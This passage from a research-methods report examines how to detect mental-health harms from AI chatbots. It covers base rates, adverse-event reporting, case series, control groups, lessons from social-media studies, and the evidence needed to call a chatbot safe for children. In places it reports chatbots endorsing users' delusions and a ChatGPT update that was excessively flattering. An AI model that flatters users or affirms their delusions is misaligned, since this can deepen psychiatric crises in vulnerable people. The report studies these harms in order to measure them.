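If the chatbot raised the risk by 10 percent, 1,100 users would die. Random variation would not hide the extra 100 deaths, since a true average of 1,000 would produce between about 940 and 1,060 deaths in 95 percent of years. But an error in the base rate easily could. If the users' true base rate were 9 per 100,000, about 900 would die without the chatbot. If the chatbot caused another 100 deaths, the total would be about the 1,000 that the analysts expected, and they would report a null finding.

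An error that large is quite likely. In the United States, the suicide rate is about 1.8 times as high at ages 20 to 24 as at ages 15 to 19. If a company thinks its young users are evenly split between those groups but 70 percent are in the older one, its estimate of expected deaths will be more than 10 percent too low. Users may also differ from other people their age in ways that matter more than age does, such as how lonely or depressed they were when they started using the product.

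The observed number of deaths is a bigger problem. When a user dies, the company usually sees only that the account has become inactive, and death certificates don't record chatbot use. Suppose 1,000 users were expected to die without the chatbot, and the chatbot caused another 100 deaths. If the connection with the chatbot became known in one death out of 100, the public would hear of 11 of the 1,100 deaths. Comparing those 11 with the 1,000 expected would make the chatbot look very safe, despite the 100 deaths it caused.

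The method works better for vaccines because clinics record who received a dose and when, and many side effects appear soon afterwards. In a group of 10 million people with 1,000 suicides a year, about 19 would happen by coincidence in the week after a single dose (1,000 × 7 ÷ 365). If the vaccine caused 100 more that week, the total would be about six times the expected number, and a 10 percent error in the base rate would hardly matter. People use chatbots daily for months, so there is no comparable week to examine. The nearest equivalent may be the period just after a company changes its model, if researchers know the date and which users received the new version.

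### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Drug regulators also invite people to report suspected side effects. In Britain, patients and health workers can use the Yellow Card scheme. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) combines voluntary reports from patients and doctors with reports that manufacturers must submit. People can report on suspicion alone, so a report does not establish that the drug caused the side effect.

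Regulators usually don't know what share of cases people report, which means they can't calculate how often a side effect occurs. They look instead for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This is called disproportionality analysis. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the product that mention the side effect, b is the number that mention only other problems, and c and d are the same counts for all other products. Suppose a reporting scheme for chatbots receives 200 reports about one companion chatbot, 30 of which mention delusions, and 5,000 about other chatbots, 250 of which mention delusions. The shares are 15 and 5 percent, so the ratio is 3, which would be a good reason to investigate.

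A ratio of 1 would not be good evidence that the companion chatbot is safe. Suppose its company raises prices and 400 angry customers use the scheme to complain. Delusions now account for 30 of 600 reports, or 5 percent, and the ratio falls to 1 even though just as many users have delusions. The ratio would also be 1 if every chatbot caused delusions equally often, for the same reason that Fang and colleagues could not detect a harm shared by all their chatbots. Publicity can raise the ratio, because people who read about chatbot delusions in the news are more likely to report them.

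A complete absence of reports is stronger evidence against harm when each case is more likely to be reported. Suppose a chatbot has caused 100 serious breakdowns. If each has a 1 percent chance of producing a report, the chance of no reports at all is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, the chance of no reports falls to 0.6 percent. An absence of reports can therefore be quite informative if people know about the reporting scheme and use it.

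No such scheme exists for most chatbots. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found few laws that require anyone to report harm from AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the systems it classes as high-risk, and of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. But its definition of "serious" leaves out many harms, and nobody has to publish the reports. California's law, and a New York law due to take effect in 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over AI, so neither would require a developer to report a teenager's breakdown.

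Researchers rely on databases of news stories, which over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's database for cases in the United States in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the danger, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The database also lists a study of psychiatric patients as an incident (OECD, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, 2026).

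Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate harm and exposure separately. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure to American users of all chatbots, and estimated that people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, with the share of bad responses falling from 60 to 33 percent, even though the total number of bad responses rose.

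Separating harm from exposure is an improvement on counting news stories, but those totals are probably much too high. The shares of bad replies appear to come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, which the company chose because its models were likely to fail them. OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. The direction of the trend may still be right, if models improved as much in ordinary conversations as in the difficult ones.

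### Two collections of cases

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published analysis of individual accounts. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them, collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After discarding duplicates and answers with too little detail, the researchers had 185 accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience read each account.

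They judged that 102 of the 185 accounts described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. Social isolation appeared in 57 percent of all accounts, the breakdown of a relationship in 33 percent and the loss of a job in 17 percent. Four accounts described a death by suicide. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Many of the other people had no known history of mental illness, although their accounts may have omitted it.

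These percentages describe the people who chose to fill in the form, so they don't measure how common such harm is among users. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records, and the raters agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The version of the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which may partly explain why isolation was much more common in their accounts.

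Omissions from the accounts are no more reliable as evidence than the percentages. Only 11 accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts and only 13 concerned someone under 18, but these counts don't show that suicidal thoughts are unusual in these crises or that children are rarely affected. The form did not ask about every outcome systematically, and Morrin and colleagues warn against treating an unmentioned outcome as one that didn't happen. Children are also less likely than worried spouses to find a support group's website.

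The Danish study uses medical records, so it doesn't depend on people volunteering accounts. Researchers searched the electronic notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms* reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, resolved disagreements by discussion, and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. Aarhus University's *New research* lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the other common problems.

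Those 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the 54,000. This happens to match OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but the two numbers measure different things, so neither confirms the other. The Danish share also doesn't measure the risk to patients who use chatbots, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 did. The 38 cases would be 1.4 percent of users if 5 percent of the patients had used one, and 0.3 percent if a quarter had. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, notes that few estimates of such use among patients exist.

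The true number of harmed patients could be higher or lower than 38. Staff record chatbot use only if a patient mentions it and the staff think it matters. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that part of the increase in such notes over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff. But some of the 38 would have become worse anyway. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause. Doctors can rarely make that kind of judgement from notes a few lines long.

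### What a control group would add

Both collections contain only cases of people who used a chatbot and became unwell. These cases are good reason to investigate, and their details can suggest what to look for. They can't show whether chatbot users become unwell more often than similar people who don't use chatbots.

A case-control study could test whether heavy chatbot use is associated with psychosis. Researchers might recruit 200 people receiving their first treatment for psychosis and 200 people of the same age, sex and neighbourhood without psychosis, then compare their earlier chatbot use. If 60 of the patients and 30 of the others had used a chatbot for more than an hour a day before the patients became ill, the odds of heavy use would be 60 ÷ 140 among the patients and 30 ÷ 170 among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.4, with a 95 percent confidence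 interval from about 1.5 to 4.0.

If 60 people in each group had been heavy users, the odds ratio would be 1, with an interval from about 0.65 to 1.5. That null finding would be useful because it would make it unlikely that heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis. Uncontrolled case reports could not support that conclusion, however many there were.

A control group would also help test explanations of why some users become ill. Morrin and colleagues found that chatbots had endorsed the beliefs of about half of the people with delusions. If chatbots just as often endorse the odd beliefs of heavy users who stay well, then endorsement alone doesn't explain who becomes ill.

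The comparison would still have weaknesses. People developing psychosis often sleep badly and withdraw from their friends before anyone notices delusions, and either could lead to more chatbot use. Patients' families may also try harder than other families to recall chatbot use. Dated chat records would help with both problems by showing when each person's use increased and what they were writing at the time.

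### What a surveillance system would need

Several researchers want to monitor chatbots as regulators monitor medicines, a practice known as post-market surveillance. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the MHRA log mental health harms linked to AI. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a common classification of harms that follow the use of a digital system, including psychosis, emotional dependence and social withdrawal. It would record these harms without assuming that the system caused them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* says that risk often builds up over days or weeks, so monitors should track how a person's use changes as well as look for single dangerous replies.

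More reports would help to uncover new problems, but they would not supply the number of users or a comparison group. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that when a harm is too private or diffuse for people to report, researchers need surveys and data from the companies. The necessary information is in different hands:

| What researchers need to know | Who could provide it |
|---|---|
| Which version each person used, when and for how long | The company |
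| Which conversations the system flagged, and how often it is wrong | The company |
| Diagnoses, hospital admissions and deaths | Health services and national registers |
| The same outcomes in similar people who don't use chatbots | Health services, if they also record chatbot use |

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows why the company's involvement matters. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model excessively flattering, and in the same month it introduced memory across chats. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, harm most often began between April and September 2025. The update may have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing, and people may have been more likely to report recent events because the form went online that August. OpenAI could compare how often its system flagged signs of psychosis among the same users before and after the update. If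 some users received the update later than others, they could serve as a comparison group. Outsiders have only the dates when harm began, which are given in 86 of the 185 accounts.

In early October 2025, Psychiatric Times (2025) criticised technology companies because they "do not carefully surveil or transparently report adverse consequences". OpenAI partly answered this criticism three weeks later when it published its estimates. But a company that chooses what to release can also withhold unfavourable results, so regulators would need the power to require the same figures from every large company on a fixed schedule. Those figures should include the system's error rates and a record of any change in method, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a fall in the rate is real.

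### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a system that studies those conversations could expose what they said and discourage people from asking for help. Henry reports in *AI chatbots and mental health* that the American Medical Association has asked Congress to limit how much sensitive information chatbot companies collect and keep, and to give users a real ability to delete their conversations. If companies adopt these measures, the conversations before a crisis will sometimes be gone when researchers look for them.

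Many useful analyses don't need the conversations. To compare versions of a model, a company could keep only the version, the month, an age band and whether the system flagged the user, then publish totals for large groups. Companies such as OpenAI already scan conversations for signs of crisis, so publishing totals would intrude little further on users' privacy. The American Medical Association wants every chatbot to recognise suicidal thoughts reliably, which requires processing what users write but not storing it for years.

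Independent researchers can sometimes learn from real conversations without receiving the raw text. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. This depended on the companies' cooperation, and although it improved a test of AI replies, it did not show what happened to the people who had the conversations.

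Linking chatbot use to hospital records makes privacy harder to protect, because someone has to match the two by identity. A separate body could do the matching, remove the names and let researchers run approved analyses without taking the data away. Conversations may still be easy to trace to a person who describes a divorce, an employer and a rare illness. The body could avoid most of that risk by linking only the dates and durations of use and the chatbot versions.

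Asking users for permission is the most respectful approach, but it would distort the results. People in the middle of a delusion, and teenagers hiding a companion chatbot from their parents, are among the least likely to agree. A study based on volunteers could therefore miss the most serious harm, while one that includes everyone would use sensitive information from people who never consented. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, there is a good case for including everyone in simple totals and asking permission before anyone reads a conversation.

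## What did the dispute over social media teach about small effects?

Researchers have argued for years about whether social media harms teenagers, using far more data than anyone has on chatbots. Both sides have found that teenagers who use social media more tend to be less happy, and that the average difference is small. They disagree about whether such a small difference is reassuring, and teams that analysed the same surveys have given opposite answers.

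### Thousands of analyses of the same surveys

In 2019 two Oxford psychologists, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, reported that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis, describes the method. The data came from two American surveys and one British one, with 355,358 participants, mostly aged 12 to 18.

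Anyone who analyses such a survey has to choose which questions count as wellbeing, which count as technology use, and whether to adjust for differences such as family income. In the British survey, the Millennium Cohort Study, adolescents answered 24 questions about wellbeing and their caregivers answered 25. A researcher could average any combination of questions from either set, use any of six measures of technology, and adjust for other differences or not. The number of possible analyses is

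(2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752

Someone who tries a few dozen of these and publishes the most striking one can make a negligible association look important. A specification curve analysis guards against that by reporting the defensible analyses together:

1. Researchers list every defensible combination of choices. Each combination is a specification.
2. They run each one and record the coefficient, which is the difference in wellbeing, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more technology use.
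3. They plot the coefficients from lowest to highest, mark which choices produced each one, and take the median.
4. They repeat the procedure on data altered to contain no association, to see how often chance produces a median as large.

Orben ran about 20,000 of the 604 million possible analyses for the British survey, because running them all would have taken too long. In step 4, none of her 500 altered samples for any survey produced a median as large as the real one.

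| Survey | Analyses | Median coefficient | Median share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | 0.1% |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | under 0.1% |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 20,004 | −0.032 | 0.4% |

The share of variation explained is roughly the square of the correlation, so 0.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.063 (√0.004). If researchers split teenagers into a heavier-using half and a lighter-using half, the two halves would be about 0.10 standard deviations apart (1.6 × 0.063, assuming bell curves). That equals the strictest margin discussed earlier, and a harm of that size could push thousands of children per million over a clinical cut-off.

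"At most" can also mislead, because 0.4 percent is the highest of three medians, not the highest result. When Orben looked only at hours of social media use in the British survey, the median share was 0.9 percent, or an r of about 0.09.

Orben concluded that the effects were "probably too small to warrant policy change". For comparison, she ran the same analysis on other parts of teenagers' lives. Being bullied was associated with low wellbeing more than four times as strongly as technology use was. The association for wearing glasses was also stronger than for technology use, and the one for eating potatoes was nearly as strong. Eating potatoes presumably doesn't lower teenagers' wellbeing, so correlations of this size can arise without any harm. But the comparisons don't show that a real harm of the same size would be trivial.

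### What the critics changed

Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, psychologists who consider social media a major cause of the rise in teenage depression, rejected this conclusion in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), a reply written with colleagues and published in the same journal. They and others have since developed the case. Their main objection is that the analysis averaged together things that should have been analyzed separately.

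The median of thousands of analyses is useful only if they all address the same question, and Orben's analyses did not. Television is the clearest example. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* points out that television has a weaker link with wellbeing than digital media does, and that teenagers have watched less of it since 2010, so it can't explain a rise in depression. Orben's own Monitoring the Future results support the distinction, since the median coefficient was −0.031 for social media and slightly positive for weekend television.

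Twenge reports that she and her colleagues used the same technique and found substantial links, especially for girls. They analysed each activity and each sex separately, and stopped scales with many subscales from dominating the result. For girls' social media use, the median coefficients ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, equivalent to roughly 1 to 6 percent of variation.

The critics also dropped some of the adjustments. In the British survey, Orben's median coefficient was −0.068 without adjustment and −0.005 with it. She adjusted for the mother's psychological distress, which could make a teenager both unhappy and more inclined to go online. But she also adjusted for closeness to parents and dislike of school, which heavy use might affect. Adjusting for a consequence of social media use can hide harm, just as adjusting for minutes of use could in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The best estimate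 is probably between the two figures.

Finally, a correlation can look tiny even when heavy users face a much higher risk, as *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues. Suppose one teenager in ten is a heavy user, and 10 percent of heavy users and 5 percent of the others are depressed. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but the correlation (r) is only 0.066, and heavy use explains 0.4 percent of the variation in who is depressed. If heavy use caused the difference, it would account for 5,000 cases of depression per million teenagers. The relationship may also not be a straight line, since some studies find that non-users are slightly worse off than light users, and a single correlation would hide that pattern.

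These objections make 0.4 percent a poor summary of the risk to girls who spend hours on social media, but they do not show that social media causes the risk. In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a median coefficient of −0.182 across both sexes, within the range that Twenge and her colleagues found for girls and social media. Unhappy teenagers probably listen to more music, and they may also spend more time on Instagram. Haidt has conceded on his site After Babel that in some of the disputed datasets, general internet use is often linked to poor mental health about as strongly as social media use is.

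The result also depends on who answers the questions. In the British survey, the median coefficient was −0.046 when adolescents rated their own wellbeing and almost zero when caregivers rated it. Caregivers may fail to notice distress, or adolescents in a bad mood may report both more screen time and more unhappiness.

Bigger surveys won't settle the matter. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in the *World Happiness Report*, used answers from more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries. A sample that large gives a very precise estimate of an association, but the pupils reported their social media use and life satisfaction at the same time, so the association alone can't show whether one affected the other.

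### When teenagers misremember their screen time

Most of these studies asked teenagers to estimate their own use, and people are bad at this. *Adolescents’ online communication and well-being* cites a review by Parry and colleagues, who concluded that such estimates are not a valid substitute for objective measures.

Random error usually makes an association look weaker. It adds variation in reported use that has nothing to do with wellbeing, so

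observed r = true r × correlation between reported and actual use

If reported and actual use correlate at 0.4, a true correlation of 0.15 between use and wellbeing would appear as 0.06. Random error in the wellbeing score would shrink it further. A null finding based on remembered hours is therefore weaker evidence of no effect than its sample size suggests.

But the error may not be random. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their screen time, the association will look stronger than it is. Orben found some support for this when she compared remembered use with time diaries, in which adolescents record what they do during the day. The two measures agreed poorly, and remembered use had the more negative correlations with wellbeing. Random error in memory alone would have made those correlations weaker. However, a diary that covers a day or two is also a noisy measure of someone's habits, which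 could explain why the diaries showed weaker correlations.

### Paying people to leave

Experiments avoid the question of which came first by assigning people to stop using social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the two largest such experiments, run before the 2020 American election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. All were adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid about a quarter of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week.

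Leaving Facebook improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result was no longer significant after the team corrected for the many other outcomes it had tested. The published comparison with earlier trials implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.09 for Facebook, so Facebook's average effect is very probably real but smaller than a margin of 0.1 standard deviations.

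The average may hide a larger effect in one group. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the score by 0.111 (the p-value implies an interval of about 0.04 to 0.18). This matches a worry raised before the experiment, but the team had not preregistered the analysis, and the evidence that the age and sex groups differed was weaker (p = 0.062). The experiment also included nobody under 18.

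The experiments mainly compared Facebook and Instagram with other screen time, just as the Replika trial compared its chatbot with word games. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Facebook cut their total app use by only 9 minutes a day, so the results don't show the effect of life without social media. The control group also took a week off, so any lasting benefit from that week would not show up as a difference between the groups. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed the study.

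In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott and three other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The analysis included 1,637 people and found a somewhat larger improvement than either of the later experiments. Allcott and colleagues list seven earlier trials that lasted at least a week, with estimates from 0.02 to 0.47 and a weighted average of 0.11.

Both extremes came from small trials, one with 151 people and the other with 140. A simple trial with 140 people can reach significance only if its estimate is at least 0.33, more than five times the Facebook effect. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.06 would take about 4,360 people per group. If journals prefer significant results, the small trials they publish will overestimate the effect. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, which reports a trial with students, calls this the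 file drawer problem, because nonsignificant results stay in a drawer, unpublished. The average of 0.11 is therefore probably too high.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled a broader set of experiments and found no reliable effect on mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that this meta-analysis mixed very short breaks with longer ones. People who give up a habit may feel worse for a day or two before they feel better. Suppose five one-day trials find that quitting makes people feel worse by 0.10, and five three-week trials of the same size find an improvement of 0.15. The pooled effect is an improvement of 0.025, which differs from the effect of both the one-day and the three-week breaks.

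This is a fair objection, but critics who choose which trials to separate after seeing the results can also create a pattern from noise. Reviewers should set the minimum length beforehand, for the same reason that researchers should set a trial's margin beforehand. Publicity doesn't guarantee a review's quality either. Mansfield et al. (2025) selected 25 of the most publicised reviews of young people's technology use and mental health, but had to replace two because of concerns about research integrity.

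Allcott and colleagues also applied ordinary observational methods to their own data. Comparisons between people and comparisons of the same people over time both gave biased estimates, sometimes in the wrong direction. Repeated surveys of chatbot users, such as Folk and Dunn's, could be biased in the same way.

### When a whole peer group changes

A trial that takes one teenager off social media leaves her friends on it. Haidt argues on After Babel that social media harms a whole generation, including those who don't use it. He says a girl might be worse off if she quit alone, even though all girls would be better off if everyone quit.

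Suppose that, on the invented loneliness scale, a pupil's own use of a platform makes her 1 point less lonely because it keeps her in touch with classmates. But when all her classmates use it, they meet less often, which makes her 4 points lonelier whether she uses it or not. A trial that assigns individual pupils to use the platform or not would find that it reduces loneliness by 1 point, even though its arrival in the school would have increased loneliness by 3 points. A larger trial would estimate the 1-point reduction more precisely but would still miss the effect of classmates' use.

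Supporters of this argument can use it to explain away any null finding from an individual trial, so it needs its own test, in which whole groups gain or lose access together. Facebook's early spread came close to such a test, because the site reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues cite a study that used those dates and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is larger than the 0.060 from individual deactivation, as the peer-group argument predicts. But the participants were students rather than adults of all ages, and Facebook had no news feed then, so the difference could have other explanations.

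Researchers could also assign whole schools at random, but they would need many more pupils because schoolmates resemble one another, like the families of similar test prompts described earlier. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 9,400 pupils in 94 schools, compared with about 3,140 pupils if they are assigned individually. The evidence from schools so far is mostly weaker than such a trial would provide. The SMART Schools study in England found no difference in wellbeing between pupils at schools with strict and lenient phone rules, but the schools had chosen their own rules.

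Australia has tried a much larger intervention, requiring major platforms since December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and three months afterwards. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or other people's. Daily use was stable at ages 12 to 13 and fell slightly at 14 to 15.

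That study measured use, not mental health. Unless many more teenagers leave, later studies that find no improvement in mental health will be weak evidence about whether social media is harmful. Suppose leaving would improve a teenager's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and 15 percent leave. The average improvement would be 0.03 standard deviations, which would take about 17,400 people per group to detect. Any benefit that depends on peers leaving too might not appear at all while most classmates remain online. A null finding would still help a government judge whether the law, as enforced, was working.

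The short period studied is another limit. The Stanford report that Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) discuss in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* also covers only three months, and the researchers who studied 408 adolescents say the full impact may take years to emerge.

The law could also push teenagers towards chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports "no statistically significant change" in their use of AI chatbots. Without a confidence interval, readers can't tell whether the result rules out a modest rise. And if few teenagers left social media, most had no reason to look for a replacement.

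### The study that Meta did not publish

Meta also ran its own deactivation study in 2020, the year of the election experiments. The public knows about it mainly through a lawsuit by American school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a project code-named Mercury. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

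The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and internally blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company for the results. Firstpost quotes an employee who disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Meta says it stopped the study because of methodological flaws, according to HackerNoon.

Meta's objection has some merit. People who have read that Facebook makes them unhappy may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having both groups deactivate for at least a week. The filings also include only what one side selected from the documents, and the published accounts give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. A week-long study could well have been flawed. But Meta could have published it and explained its flaws, so that outsiders could judge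 how much weight it deserved.

The election experiments worked differently, although Meta employees were among the researchers. The outside academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text. The team registered its plans in advance, and Meta could not block publication. As a result, a finding mildly unfavourable to Meta became public.

Selective publication can make the published record misleading even when every trial is sound and accurately reported, unlike Study 329. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by d = 0.2 and its maker runs ten trials with 100 people in each group. Each trial has about a 29 percent chance of detecting the harm, so about three will find it and seven will not. If the company publishes only those seven, readers will see only null findings, and averaging the published estimates would give about 0.13 instead of 0.20. The file drawer problem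 has the opposite effect when journals reject null findings, so readers need to know how many studies were started as well as how many were published.

### Which lessons apply to chatbots

The warning about averages also applies to "AI use", which covers homework help and romantic role-play. These have even less in common than television and Instagram. A survey that combines them could find almost no association with wellbeing even if companion users fare badly. Researchers should separate these uses and examine heavy users, but they should choose the groups before they see the results. Otherwise they could try different groupings until one showed harm, and they could have as many to try as Orben had ways to analyse the British survey.

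Researchers could measure chatbot use more accurately than they measured social media use, because chatbot companies record to the minute when each account is in use. With access to those records, researchers would not have to rely on participants' memories. The records would miss conversations on a second account or with a rival chatbot, and the Instagram experiment shows how readily people switch. A trial that asks teenagers to give up one companion chatbot should check whether they move to another.

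Peer effects probably matter less for companion chatbots than for social media. A teenager who gives up a chatbot does not lose touch with classmates, as she might if she left Instagram, so a trial that randomizes individuals should capture more of the effect. It would still miss some harm if friends who confide in chatbots have less time for her.

The size of the social media effect cannot be applied to chatbots. An improvement of 0.06 among adults who left Facebook does not predict what happens when a 13-year-old confides in a chatbot every night. One worry about social media is that users compare themselves with other people, while a companion chatbot offers private attention and agreement.

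Researchers can also still study many children before they first use a chatbot, an opportunity largely lost with social media. By the time the big deactivation experiments began, nearly everyone researchers wanted to study had used the platforms for years. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 42 percent of American children aged 9 to 12 had never used a chatbot. Where schools already plan to introduce an AI tutor, researchers could randomly choose which schools start first and compare pupils' wellbeing before the others start. That would capture effects on whole classes without giving any child a product the school had not already chosen. It would not test companion chatbots, which children mostly find for themselves.

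## What evidence would justify calling a chatbot safe for children?

No set of studies could justify calling a chatbot "safe for children" without qualification, because nobody has specified what result would disprove the claim. Narrower claims can be tested, and a company could support several of them within about a year of launch.

### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
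|---|---|---|
| "This version passed these tests on this date" | Published scenarios, number of independent conversations, pass mark and failures | Every effect on users |
| "Under 1 in 1,000 conversations of these kinds produce a harmful reply" | About 3,000 independent conversations without one | Other kinds of conversation, and effects on users |
| "No average harm above d = 0.1 over six months at about half an hour a day" | A randomised trial with a preset margin and a comparison group that carries on as usual | Heavier use, later harm, harm to a minority, rare events |
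| "No average harm above d = 0.2 among teenagers who were already distressed" | Enough distressed teenagers in that trial, identified by a rule set in advance | Harm to other vulnerable groups |
| "Fewer than a stated number of extra hospital admissions for self-harm per 100,000 users a year" | Health records linked to chatbot use, with comparable non-users | Smaller increases, and crises that never reach a hospital |
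| "Safe for children" | Nobody can say until the claim is more specific | |

A company can't skip the lower levels of evidence, because a chatbot could pass a six-month trial and still, in one of every 50,000 conversations, tell a suicidal teenager how to die.

To test whether a chatbot is safe for children, an evaluator must specify the population, the use, the outcome, the margin of acceptable harm and the period. Two age bands, three uses (homework, advice and companionship), four outcomes (depression, loneliness, dependence and self-harm) and two periods produce 48 different claims, before anyone chooses a margin. Good evidence that 16-year-olds can use a chatbot for homework for six months without becoming depressed supports only one of these claims. It is little help in judging whether a 13-year-old can safely use a chatbot as a romantic companion.

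The claim that a chatbot is safe for children can't be tested without a margin, meaning the largest harm that would still count as safe. Otherwise, a critic can always say that safety is unproven, because no study can rule out all harm, and the company can always dismiss any harm a study finds as too small to count.

When people call a car seat safe without naming five conditions, they mean that it met a published standard, and experts broadly agree on what a car seat has to withstand. They don't yet agree in the same way about psychological harm from chatbots. Until they do, a company that wants to call its chatbot safe should print the five conditions beside the word "safe" or make the narrower claim instead.

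### An evidence package for ages 13 to 17

A company might want to offer a companion chatbot to Americans aged 13 to 17 and expect them to use it for about half an hour a day. The following evidence would support most of the claims on the ladder. It would not support any claim about 10-year-olds, so even complete success would not justify calling the chatbot safe for "children".

Before launch, testers would hold conversations of 20 or more turns through the same interface that teenagers use. Some simulated users would decline help, and some accounts would already have weeks of history. If testers write ten variations of each scenario and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, they need 1.9 times as many conversations as they would if all results were independent. This raises the 3,000 conversations in the table to 5,700, from 570 scenarios. At VERA-MH's price of about $1.10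 per conversation, that would cost roughly $6,300, though the accounts with a history would take much more staff time. To support the claim even if one reply is harmful, testers would need about 9,000 conversations.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, shows the kind of variety such tests need. It scored ten AI models on 809 measures in 48,540 simulated conversations, and found that the models' rankings changed with the age of the simulated user. That averages only six conversations per model on each measure, so a clean result on a single measure would mean little, as with KORA's app ratings. The automated judge also disagreed with most of the human experts in about one in six reviewed cases. At that rate, its errors could outnumber real harms that occur 1 time in 1,000, so people would have to read every reply the judge flags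 and a large sample of those it clears.

Companies often release products in stages, and researchers can turn this into a trial. Teenagers who sign up with a parent's permission would be assigned at random to get access either immediately or after six months. Nobody would receive a companion chatbot they hadn't asked for, and the waiting group would carry on as usual. Researchers would register the plan in advance and require the chatbot to pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1 on both depression symptoms and loneliness.

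If each outcome has 90 percent power, the chance of passing both when the chatbot does no harm is at least 80 percent. This takes 1,713 people per group, but teenagers won't follow the plan perfectly. If 80 percent of the access group and 10 percent of the waiting group use the chatbot, a harm of 0.1 among users would appear as a difference of only 0.07 between the groups. The trial should use 0.07 as its margin, because otherwise poor compliance would make the chatbot more likely to pass.

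| Step | People per group |
|---|---|
| Margin of 0.1, 90 percent power on each outcome | 1,713 |
| Margin reduced to 0.07 (÷ 0.7²) | 3,496 |
| Adjustment for starting scores, with a correlation of 0.5 (× 0.75) | 2,622 |
| Allowance for 15 percent dropping out (÷ 0.85) | 3,085 |

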